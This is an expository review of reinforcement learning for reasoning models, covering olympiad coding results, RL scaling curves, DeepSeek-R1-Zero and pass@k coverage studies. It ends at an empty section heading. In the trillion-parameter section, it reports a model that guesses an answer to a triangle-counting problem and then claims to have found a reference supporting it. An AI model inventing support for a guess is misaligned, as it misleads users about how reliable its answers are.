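The continued training raised the Codeforces rating by 134 points, and the selection procedure added another 407, 285 of them from simply rejecting programs that failed the public tests. At the Olympiad, o1-ioi competed live with 50 submissions per problem and scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection, the score was 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold. The model had already written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the selection procedure missed too many of them under the 50-submission limit.

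OpenAI trained o3 with more reinforcement learning, and it no longer needed the hand-built procedure. The model wrote 1,024 programs for each IOI problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation, for a score of 395.64. In its chain of thought, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, ran both on small random inputs and compared the results. Nobody had programmed this check into the system, and it partly replaces the clustering used for o1-ioi. A model that tests its own work this way can raise its pass@1 a lot even if it finds few approaches that the earlier model never produced.

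OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning alone can reach this level, but its evidence is incomplete. The Codeforces rating of 2724 relied on choosing among many attempts. OpenAI generated 1,162 programs per problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function and submitted up to ten. On one problem, only 9 of the 1,162 were correct, so ten programs picked at random would have included a correct one about 8% of the time. With the ranking, the fourth submission passed. The IOI score is clearer evidence because its selection rule was very simple.

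The comparison between models is also uncontrolled, because OpenAI does not say whether GPT-4o, o1 and o3 share a base model or how their other training differed. The step from o1 to o1-ioi without selection isolates reinforcement learning best, since o1-ioi continued training from o1's checkpoint, but this is the smallest step in the table. The paper lists how many of o3's attempts succeeded on each Codeforces problem but gives no such counts for the earlier models, so we cannot tell whether o3 solved problems that GPT-4o would have missed in a thousand attempts.

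### NVIDIA's Olympiad systems

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, come closer to separating the contributions of the training stages, because they measured one model after each stage. The NVIDIA team began with Nemotron-3-Nano, a reasoning model the company had already released. It has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. The team collected 22,000 contest problems, removed any that overlapped with their benchmarks, and had another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write 1.2 million solutions with full reasoning. They fine-tuned Nemotron on these solutions three times over, then applied GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and a reward of 1 only for full credit.

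The last stage, GenCorrect, is a search procedure with no training. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs, software picks ten that differ from each other, and the contest grader returns their scores on each subtask. The model receives those scores and a few of the earlier programs before it writes the next batch. Five rounds of ten use up the 50 submissions the IOI allows for each problem.

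| Small model | IOI 2025, points of 600 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one attempt | 130 | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| After SFT | 280 | 47.3% | 70.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| With GenCorrect | 468 | 78% | – |

The ICPC is the main contest for university teams, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of olympiad-style problems. SFT produced between 89% and 98% of the single-attempt improvement on each benchmark. On IOI 2025, SFT added 150 points, reinforcement learning added 11, and the GenCorrect search added 177, which took the model past the gold threshold of 438.3. These figures depend on the order of the stages. The SFT data included examples of the teacher improving an earlier solution, which is practice for GenCorrect, so some of the 177 points are due to training.

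Reinforcement learning did not make up for skipping SFT. Thirty steps raised the starting model's IOI result from 21.7% to 24.9% of the points, while the fully fine-tuned model reached 48.7% after 30 steps. But the reinforcement learning was very brief. Ficek and colleagues kept the model from step 39, by which time it had written about 40,000 programs for at most 2,496 problems, less than one pass through the training set. In SFT it had processed 3.6 million examples. They suggest the gain was also small because the rollouts in many groups all passed or all failed, and because a single reward had to cover attempts of up to 255,000 tokens. The experiment shows that a short run added little after heavy SFT, but not what a run on the scale of o3's would have added.

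*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a recipe for a model of the same size that relied more on reinforcement learning, with a sequence of reinforcement learning stages combined with on-policy distillation. With a search of up to 2,000 generations, the model scored 439.28 on IOI 2025, also a gold medal. In the NVIDIA team's single-attempt tests, it earned 37.2% of the points, against 48.5% for the team's own small model, which had heavier SFT. The two recipes also used different data and teachers, so the gap can't be attributed to the balance between SFT and reinforcement learning alone.

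The source of the SFT traces also makes it harder to tell how much reinforcement learning contributed. The traces came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 55.3% on IOI 2025 in one attempt and whose developer has relied on large-scale reinforcement learning since DeepSeek-R1. By imitating them, the small model probably learned some habits that reinforcement learning had first produced in its teacher.

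The training as a whole did expand what the small model could solve. Counting the best result on each subtask across 200 attempts, the starting model scored 272. The trained model scored 291 in one attempt and 461 across 200. Most of this gain probably came from the teacher, but the paper reports no 200-attempt score for the model after SFT alone, so reinforcement learning's share is unknown.

Because of the cost, the team used no reinforcement learning on contest problems for its large, 550-billion-parameter model. After SFT on 477,642 of DeepSeek's traces, the model scored 304 points in one attempt and 502 with GenCorrect. But the checkpoint the team started from had already been trained with reinforcement learning (RLVR), and NVIDIA had used it as a teacher for its general-purpose model. SFT raised its single-attempt score only from 45.5% to 50.7% of the points.

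For the 2026 Olympiad, the team replaced the teacher with GLM-5.2, a stronger model that solves the problems with shorter outputs. The large model's single-attempt result on IOI 2025 rose to 59.4%. The team then compressed the model, which lowered that result by 6.6 points but made it generate text 3.7 times as fast, and expanded the last search round to 1,000 programs per problem. The system ran on up to 760 GPUs during the contest, before the problems were public, and scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the winner, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

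The system had the same time limits, submission limits and ban on internet access as the contestants, but it ran unofficially and the organisers did not supervise it. Five later runs with the standard search averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the result was not due to luck, and the wider last round may have made little difference. No contestant writes 1,800 programs for a problem, so the comparison is between a person and a whole system. On IOI 2025, a single attempt by the compressed model earned 52.8% of the points, or about 317.

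### How scores grow with training compute

Thirty-nine steps of reinforcement learning added 11 points, and a longer run might add far more or might level off. In a chart published with o1 and reprinted in the programming paper, OpenAI showed that accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose in a nearly straight line as reinforcement learning compute grew, on a scale where each step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. Thinking longer at test time gave a similar line. A straight line on such a scale means diminishing returns, because each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

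Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU hours on the shape of this curve. They fit the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R(C) is the average pass rate on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

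Suppose a model starts at 25%, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 4,000 GPU hours and B is 1. After 1,000 hours it has made a fifth of its total gain and scores 32%. It scores 42.5% after 4,000 hours and 53% after 16,000, so each fourfold increase in compute added 10.5 points. The next one, to 64,000 hours, adds only about 5 points, and any amount of compute beyond that could add only about 2 more. The middle of the curve looks like OpenAI's straight line, so it is impossible to tell from that line alone how near the ceiling is.

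In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU hours. The curve they fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Most of their experiments used mathematics, but a joint run on mathematics and code followed the same kind of curve in both subjects.

The ceiling depends on the method. In one early recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Raising the limit on output length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it overtook the small model's final result with a sixth of the small model's reinforcement learning compute. A run that levels off has therefore reached the limit of that recipe on that model and those problems, which may be well below what the model could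 learn. The curve also tracks average success per attempt, so it cannot show whether the model is solving new problems or just solving more often the ones it could already solve.

Forecasts for code are less reliable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped formula with a straight line on the same logarithmic scale. Both fit the measured part of the runs almost perfectly, because most runs stop long before the plateau. Extrapolations to twice the compute worked well in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning, where training was noisier.

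### Longer outputs and Ord's argument

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that the main benefit of reinforcement learning is that it lets models make good use of longer outputs. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, its likely starting point. With the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only somewhat better. Most of its advantage came from being able to reason for about 30 times as long and keep improving. Developers pay for the training once, but the extra tokens cost money every time the model answers.

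Ord then estimated an exchange rate from OpenAI's chart. Thinking 100 times longer took o1 from about 20% to 80% on AIME. Training with 100 times more reinforcement learning took it from about 33% to 66%, a slope roughly half as steep. Ord concluded that 10,000 times more training compute is needed to match 100 times more thinking, or ten times more training to match three times more thinking. (The endpoints taken literally give a factor of about 4,300. On a later chart, o1 and o3 together went from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which is nearer to Ord's figure.)

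Such poor returns did not matter while reinforcement learning was cheap. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training bill by less than a tenth. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. Ord thought that leading companies were close to this point and that cheap growth would end after another jump or two. If the SemiAnalysis estimate is right, companies have since kept shifting compute towards post-training, but this shows only that they consider the returns worth the money.

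Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains come largely with longer outputs but disputes Ord's estimate of how much reinforcement learning it takes to match the gain from longer thinking. It objects that the charts contain few data points and that the original has no numbers on its compute axis. Ord had partly addressed the second complaint in a longer version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which reproduces a labelled copy confirming the 100-fold range. The more serious objection is that better algorithms change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their own recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO on the same scale. Doubling the slope of OpenAI's curve would put reinforcement learning level with longer thinking and reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100. Those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3,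 so they give reason to doubt Ord's factor but don't establish a better one.

Epoch AI also points out that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, one OpenAI model needed 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% in April 2025, and by December a newer one needed 5 million. Each of the newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold.

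By Ord's own account, reinforcement learning made the longer chains of thought useful, so his numbers, even if right, do not imply that the starting model could have matched the trained one by thinking longer. Similarly, the Llama models that kept resubmitting the same failed program gained little from extra attempts until training taught them to respond to the error messages. How to divide the credit between the training and the extra tokens is partly arbitrary, because neither would have produced the result alone.

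Contest results fit the argument only loosely. OpenAI did not hold output length fixed when it compared ratings, so we can't tell from its table how much of o3's lead over o1 came from longer thinking. The NVIDIA team did record lengths, and the better teacher model gave shorter answers. GLM-5.2 averaged about 86,000 tokens per answer on IOI 2025 and earned 66.0% of the points, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged about 120,000 and earned 55.3%. These models come from different companies, so little can be concluded from the figures about reinforcement learning itself. A fairer test would compare the same model before and after training under the same token limit.

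## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and reinforcement learning straight from a base model

Most of the systems that did well in programming contests learned both by imitating worked solutions and from rewards, so it is hard to tell what each method taught them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released alongside R1 in January 2025, is a simpler case because it went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in between, a procedure researchers call zero RL. If a model trained this way shows a new behaviour after training, either reinforcement learning produced it or the base model already had it but rarely showed it.

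During the run, mathematics scores rose steeply, answers grew much longer, and the model began to interrupt itself to check its work. DeepSeek took the self-checking as a sign that a model can learn to reason from rewards alone. Research from 2026 suggests that self-checking usually comes from earlier training data, though reinforcement learning can make a model use it more often and more effectively.

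### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. They trained it with GRPO, which scores each attempt against the others on the same problem. They instructed the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but gave no advice on how to reason because they wanted to see what it would do on its own.

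The reward came from two rules, one checking whether the answer was right and the other whether the reasoning was between its markers. The researchers avoided learned reward models because a model may learn to exploit them during a long training run. Training took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs.

According to the January preprint, accuracy on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The later version in *Nature* gives a final score of 77.9%, or about two more of the 30 questions correct, and Nature Asia reports the same figure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score is 73.3% in the preprint and 75.8% in the later version. The coding scores are the same in both.

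Some of the rise on AIME probably came from the base model learning to follow the template and finish with a readable answer. Better formatting can't explain all of it, though, because it would have helped easy and hard problems at about the same time. On MATH, a collection of problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the easy levels soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level kept rising, from about 55% to 90%.

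Guo and colleagues give no coding score for the base model, so how much the run improved its coding is unknown. The nearest comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek made from the same base by ordinary post-training. R1-Zero did better on contest problems, the kind its training rewarded. It scored 50.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent ones, against 36.2% for DeepSeek-V3, and its Codeforces rating was 1444 against 1134. But it scored only 12.2% on Aider Polyglot, which requires a model to edit code and return the changes in a fixed format, against 49.6% for DeepSeek-V3. It also followed format instructions less well than its own base model, scoring 46.6% on the benchmark IFEval against the base model's 58.6%.

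### Longer answers and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no rule rewarded length. Guo and colleagues describe this as the model learning to spend more time thinking. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which later applied zero RL to a trillion-parameter model, reports that answers kept growing even on easy questions the model already got right at the first attempt. In a test on a smaller model, raising the length limit from 16,000 tokens to 32,000 made answers nearly twice as long but barely raised the reward. This was partly because the update added up the contributions of all the tokens in an answer, so long answers counted for more. Dividing by the answer's length stopped the growth. DeepSeek's formula was different, so this may not explain R1-Zero's longer answers, but it does mean that length alone is poor evidence of better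 reasoning.

The best-known example of R1-Zero's self-checking comes from a partly trained version working on an equation with nested square roots. After several lines of algebra it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and goes back to the original equation. Guo and colleagues present this as the model learning to rethink its first approach. However, after the interruption the model repeats the same steps of squaring both sides, isolating the remaining root and squaring again, and the excerpt stops before any answer, so it doesn't show that the check found anything.

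The researchers also counted uses of ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end of the run. If the count is per answer, longer answers could explain much of the increase. The model hardly used "wait" early on, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more after step 8,000. The researchers doubled the limit on answer length at step 8,200, so the extra room may have contributed.

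### What R1 added

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed Chinese with English. To fix this, Guo and colleagues trained a second model, R1, from the same base in four stages:

1. They fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of clear reasoning. To make them, they selected correct answers from R1-Zero, and human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in a more natural style.
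2. They applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. They collected about 600,000 correct answers, mostly from the resulting model, added 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set.
4. They applied reinforcement learning again, this time on general requests as well as reasoning problems.

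| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | Aider Polyglot | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 50.0% | 1444 | 12.2% | 46.6% |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 57.5% | 1534 | 6.7% | 71.7% |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 63.5% | 1687 | 25.6% | 72.0% |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 64.6% | 1746 | 44.8% | 78.1% |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 2029 | 53.3% | 83.3% |

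The first round of SFT made the model much better at following instructions, but it scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME. Reinforcement learning in stage 2 recovered most of the difference. Stage 3 returned to the base model and fine-tuned it on other models' answers, without reinforcement learning. The resulting model still scored slightly higher on AIME than the stage 2 model, which had supplied most of its reasoning examples. The base model could therefore learn by imitation from examples that reinforcement learning had produced.

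R1's visible reasoning was conversational and written in the first person. DeepSeek put that tone into the fine-tuning data because it expected users to find it more engaging. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no pronoun. Guo and colleagues warn that R1's vivid style mainly reflects their design choices and may lead users to trust the model too much.

### Reinforcement learning or imitation for smaller models

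Guo and colleagues applied the R1-Zero method to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model to see whether it would work on a smaller model. They trained for more than 10,000 steps with 512 attempts per step, so the model made over five million attempts at problems in mathematics, code and science. For comparison, they used distillation, fine-tuning the same base model on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, with no reinforcement learning.

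| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Distillation scored higher on every test, by 17 points on LiveCodeBench and almost 26 on AIME. Tang and colleagues found a similar gap on a base model with 104 billion parameters. The model scored 71.2% on AIME 2024 after zero RL and 86.2% after fine-tuning on answers from their trillion-parameter model.

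A likely reason is that a small model rarely produces a good long solution by itself, so reinforcement learning has little to reinforce. In DeepSeek's early trials, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, and their AIME scores hardly improved. Distillation gives the small model complete solutions to copy from the start.

A developer with a small model and access to a strong teacher should therefore probably begin with distillation. The experiment is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning in general, because the teacher's reasoning came from reinforcement learning on a much larger model, and the comparison doesn't count the resources that training took. Guo and colleagues expected reinforcement learning after distillation to raise the small models' scores further, but they didn't try it. The scores also don't show whether distillation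 widened the model's coverage.

The benefit was also uneven for the smallest distilled model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME, 28.9% to 9.3%, but solved only 16.9% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with GPT-4o's 32.9%.

### Where the word "wait" comes from

Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, as well as a large amount of step-by-step reasoning about mathematics and code. They suggest that this let the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones.

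To check whether the gains depended on pretraining text from other reasoning models, DeepSeek ran zero RL on Qwen2-Math-7B. That model came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, so its pretraining data could not have included text copied from o1 or later reasoning models. After zero RL, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version with ordinary post-training. Zero RL can therefore raise scores without such text. The experiment doesn't settle where self-checking comes from, because a higher score doesn't show that the model had begun to check itself.

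Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the most recognisable sign of self-checking, the word "wait". They sampled answers to mathematics problems from 120 models and training checkpoints and counted how often the word appeared. Eighteen of the models had come from zero RL on base models that almost never wrote it. Their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 still wrote "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4% on MATH-500 and used the word four times in 2.4 million tokens. (Its base model scored badly partly because of the prompt template, so the real gain was smaller.)

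By contrast, of 14 models that started without the word "wait" and had SFT on written-out reasoning, 13 began using it, and the median for the group was 3.5 uses per 1,000 tokens. In OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage, "wait" was almost absent after the main part of pretraining. Its rate rose to 4.0 per 1,000 tokens after mid-training, a later stage whose data included step-by-step solutions written by models. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4.

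Reinforcement learning does not always make a model write "wait" more often. Kou and colleagues ran their own version of GRPO on the same OLMo-3 base model, and after 400 steps it wrote the word about a fifth less often. They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 examples to teach it to write "wait". After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, that model had stopped using the word, while its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

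Where a model kept using the word "wait", reinforcement learning could make it more useful. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error added, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Reinforcement learning raised the rate from 47.1% to 73.7% after solutions with an error, and from 19.9% to 25.4% after those without. If half of all solutions contained an error, a "wait" would have followed a real one 70% of the time before training (47.1 out of 67.0) and 74% of the time after it (73.7 out of 99.1), so the word also became a slightly more reliable warning.

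Counting the word "wait" is an imperfect way to measure how often a model checks its work, because a model can do so without writing the word. But Kou and colleagues cite several studies that also found reflective behaviour in base models before any reinforcement learning, including *Cognitive Behaviors That Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* by Gandhi and others (2025).

It is unclear whether reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to write "wait" or made it use a word it could already produce more often. The model hardly wrote "wait" early in training and wrote it often by the end, but its base model's training data contained plenty of reasoning, so the word may have been available and rarely used. The one exception among Kou's 18 models is similar. Its base, Qwen3-4B, wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and after zero RL the rate was 0.29 per 1,000. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word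 was latent after pretraining there too, but they can't confirm this because they don't know whether the pretraining data contained examples of models reasoning. The models they trained or collected also stop at 32 billion parameters, so they can't rule out that much larger models behave differently.

### Zero RL at a trillion parameters

Tang and colleagues, mainly at Renmin University of China and Ant Group, ran reinforcement learning directly on a base model with one trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active per token. Like DeepSeek, they rewarded correct answers and correct formatting. They tested the model only on mathematics. After a first stage of 3,600 steps, it scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 and 84.2% on AIME 2026, while a smaller model with 104 billion parameters was still far behind after 5,200 steps. In later stages, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on shortened versions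 of its own correct answers and then resumed reinforcement learning, which raised the scores to 93.5% and 92.5%.

The large model began to number its steps, try second methods and substitute its answers back into the problem. The smaller one had needed a specially designed reward before it structured and checked its work. Tang and colleagues conclude that scale makes such rewards unnecessary, but they support this with selected examples and don't count how often the model checked itself or how often this corrected an error. The large model also used phrases that clearly came from pretraining, such as "brain fart" when it flagged a possible mistake and "wing it" before guessing. The researchers attribute these to internet forums.

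Some of the model's apparent checking also verified nothing. In one example, the model is asked to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn. It gives up, guesses 20, and then says it has found a reference to a similar problem that supports this answer. The correct number is 110. Tang and colleagues use the example to show that the model will guess when it seems to be running out of room for its response, since an unfinished answer earns no reward.

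They also used the run to test whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions or makes existing ones more likely, and concluded that it does the first and then the second. In an early "discovery" phase, pass@1024 (success in at least one of 1,024 attempts) rose. In the later "sharpening" phase, it levelled off while pass@1 kept rising.

This is the pattern sharpening should produce, so the evidence for it is fairly direct. But pass@1024 could also have levelled off because the test had few unsolved problems left.

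The early rise is harder to interpret. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer about 64% of the time. A model that only learned to finish its answers and put a plausible number in the right place could raise its pass@1024 without reasoning any better. The researchers also raised the length limit in steps from 4,000 tokens to 64,000 during the first stage, so the model could produce solutions that were previously too long.

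Even if the early rise reflects better reasoning, Tang and colleagues don't think the model invented that reasoning. They use "discovery" to mean bringing out patterns that were dormant after pretraining, and they argue that reinforcement learning cannot supply a mathematical idea that the pretraining data lacked. Their experiment doesn't test that claim, because a test would need problems that depend on an idea known to be missing from the base model's training.

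## Testing whether trained models solve problems the original cannot

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score without enabling it to solve any problem the original model could not. To check for this, researchers give the original and trained models many attempts at the same problems and compare which problems each solves at least once. Yue and colleagues published the best-known comparison in April 2025. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and usually solved more. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR, as developers then practised it, makes a model more reliable but does not expand the range of problems it can solve, and often narrows that range.

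Other researchers have since replicated the finding, proposed explanations for it and disputed the counting method. In code, where lucky guesses are rare, most measured changes in coverage are small, and studies disagree about their direction.

### Many attempts at the same problem

If training only makes existing answers more likely, the starting model should catch up as k, the number of attempts, grows. Coverage can even fall while the average score rises. Suppose the starting model solves each of two problems on 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves one problem on 60% of attempts and never solves the other. Average pass@1 has risen to 30%, but pass@256 has fallen to about 50%, and the starting model has higher coverage at 35 or more attempts. If training had instead raised the success rate on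 both problems to 30%, pass@1 would be the same, but pass@256 would be almost 100%.

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested released models that other teams had trained directly from base models. The base models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained and base models got the same prompts, without worked examples that would have helped the base models follow the required format.

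On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. On the AIME 2024 competition, two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started up to 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. *Flat-RLVR* (October 2026) found the same pattern when comparing two base models with their GRPO-trained versions at up to 256 attempts.

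### Code, where guessing rarely works

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k in mathematics. On AIME, 256 random guesses include the right answer 23% of the time. Programs are much harder to guess. Even if every test has only two possible outputs, a program that answers at random passes 30 tests about once in a billion attempts.

Yue and colleagues tested two coding models. The first, CodeR1-Zero-Qwen2.5-7B, had already been trained with GRPO for 832 steps on 12,000 programming exercises. They ran it on 279 LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to January 2025, and on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python tasks. They tested the second, DeepCoder-14B, then the strongest open coding model trained this way, only on LiveCodeBench because of the cost. As in mathematics, the trained models' curves started higher, with the original models catching up.

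They also list which of about 50 consecutive LiveCodeBench problems the 7-billion-parameter models solved. The starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The trained model missed four of the problems the starting model solved, and solved one that the starting model missed. Some of these differences may be due to chance. A model with a 1-in-128 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 37% chance of failing 128 attempts in a row.

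Neither run began from a base model. Despite the "Zero" in its name, CodeR1-Zero started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which had already had ordinary post-training. DeepCoder started from a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions, so it had probably learned behaviors that reinforcement learning had produced in R1. Yue and colleagues followed common practice in starting from tuned models, because training code models directly from a base model was unstable and not very effective. Their coding results therefore show what another round of training added to an already tuned model, but not that pretraining supplied everything the trained model could do.

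In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about code. (This Wen is not the author of the study on misleading programs.) They compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with its starting model, also distilled from R1, on six versions of LiveCodeBench. On most versions, the trained model still did clearly better at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Another trained model, Skywork-OR1, also outperformed the same starting model, and when many attempts were allowed, the entire difference came from medium and hard problems.

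Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested the same two 7-billion-parameter models with 2,048 attempts per problem and found almost no change. The table gives their counts for 323 LiveCodeBench problems, along with those for NVIDIA's smaller model ProRL-1.5B-v1 and Yue's list.

| Trained model | Both models solved | Only the starting model solved | Only the trained model solved |
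|---|---|---|---|
| CodeR1-Zero-7B (Yue, about 50 problems) | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B (Wu) | 197 | 6 | 5 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B (Wu) | 196 | 7 | 5 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 (Wu) | 129 | 21 | 10 |

The starting model may have caught up in the extra attempts beyond the point where Wen and colleagues stopped, or the two teams may have used different settings. Either way, Wu's counts for the 7-billion-parameter models don't support a large gain or loss in coverage, and only the smallest model lost much.

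### Did the starting model already have the answers?

Yue and colleagues also asked whether the trained model's reasoning was new to its base model. They measured this with perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token),

which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. A perplexity of 1.2 means that the model gave each token a probability of about 83% on average. For two AIME problems, they took 16 answers from a trained model and scored them with its base model. The perplexities fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the trained model was writing the kind of answer the base model already tended to write. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths were all present in the base model.

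Two problems are little evidence for such a broad claim, and perplexity is an average over tokens, which can hide the step that matters. Suppose a 1,000-token answer depends on one idea, and the base model gives the token that introduces it a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the other tokens have a perplexity of 1.20, the whole answer has a perplexity of 1.21, which looks ordinary even though the base model would almost never write that answer.

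Wu and colleagues also measured how well the original and trained models predicted solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They used perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. On the few olympiad problems that only the trained model had solved, training lowered the perplexity of DeepSeek-R1's solutions from 1.41 to 1.28. On AIME 2024 problems that neither the original nor the trained model solved, training raised the perplexity of Sonnet 4's solutions from 8.76 to 14.91.

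Distillation did widen the range of problems the model could solve. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models trained from it, one by reinforcement learning and one by fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The distilled model solved a substantially larger share of the problems than the base model at every number of attempts.

That comparison did not hold the training problems constant, but a later one by Wu and colleagues did. They trained the same base model on one set of mathematics problems with either SFT or DAPO, a variant of GRPO. SFT kept or raised coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, DAPO led by 40.8% to 36.0% with one attempt, but SFT led by 66.9% to 55.2% with 256 attempts. The experiment shows that this base model could learn to solve more problems. It does not show that reinforcement learning wasted the information it had,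 because SFT had worked solutions to copy and DAPO did not.

### How coverage changes during a run

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and held out 821 similar problems for testing. By step 450, the model had gone through the training set about 29 times.

| GRPO steps | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Held-out pass@1 | Held-out pass@256 |
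|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. Results on the held-out problems suggest that much of this late improvement was not worthwhile. On those problems, pass@1 rose 14.9 points in the first 150 steps and pass@256 fell 0.8 points. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell 4.4 points.

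Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO. On the held-out problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six scored slightly above the base model's 69.1%. So training does not have to narrow coverage, at least in a short run.

They then subtracted each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. If training had sharpened the base model perfectly, the trained model would solve on its first attempt everything the base model solved in 256, and the gap would be zero. For all six algorithms it was more than 40 points. So even if reinforcement learning only sharpens, these methods left most of the possible gain unclaimed. (Another method, power sampling, sharpens a model's answers without training it at all.)

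### Answers the model never samples

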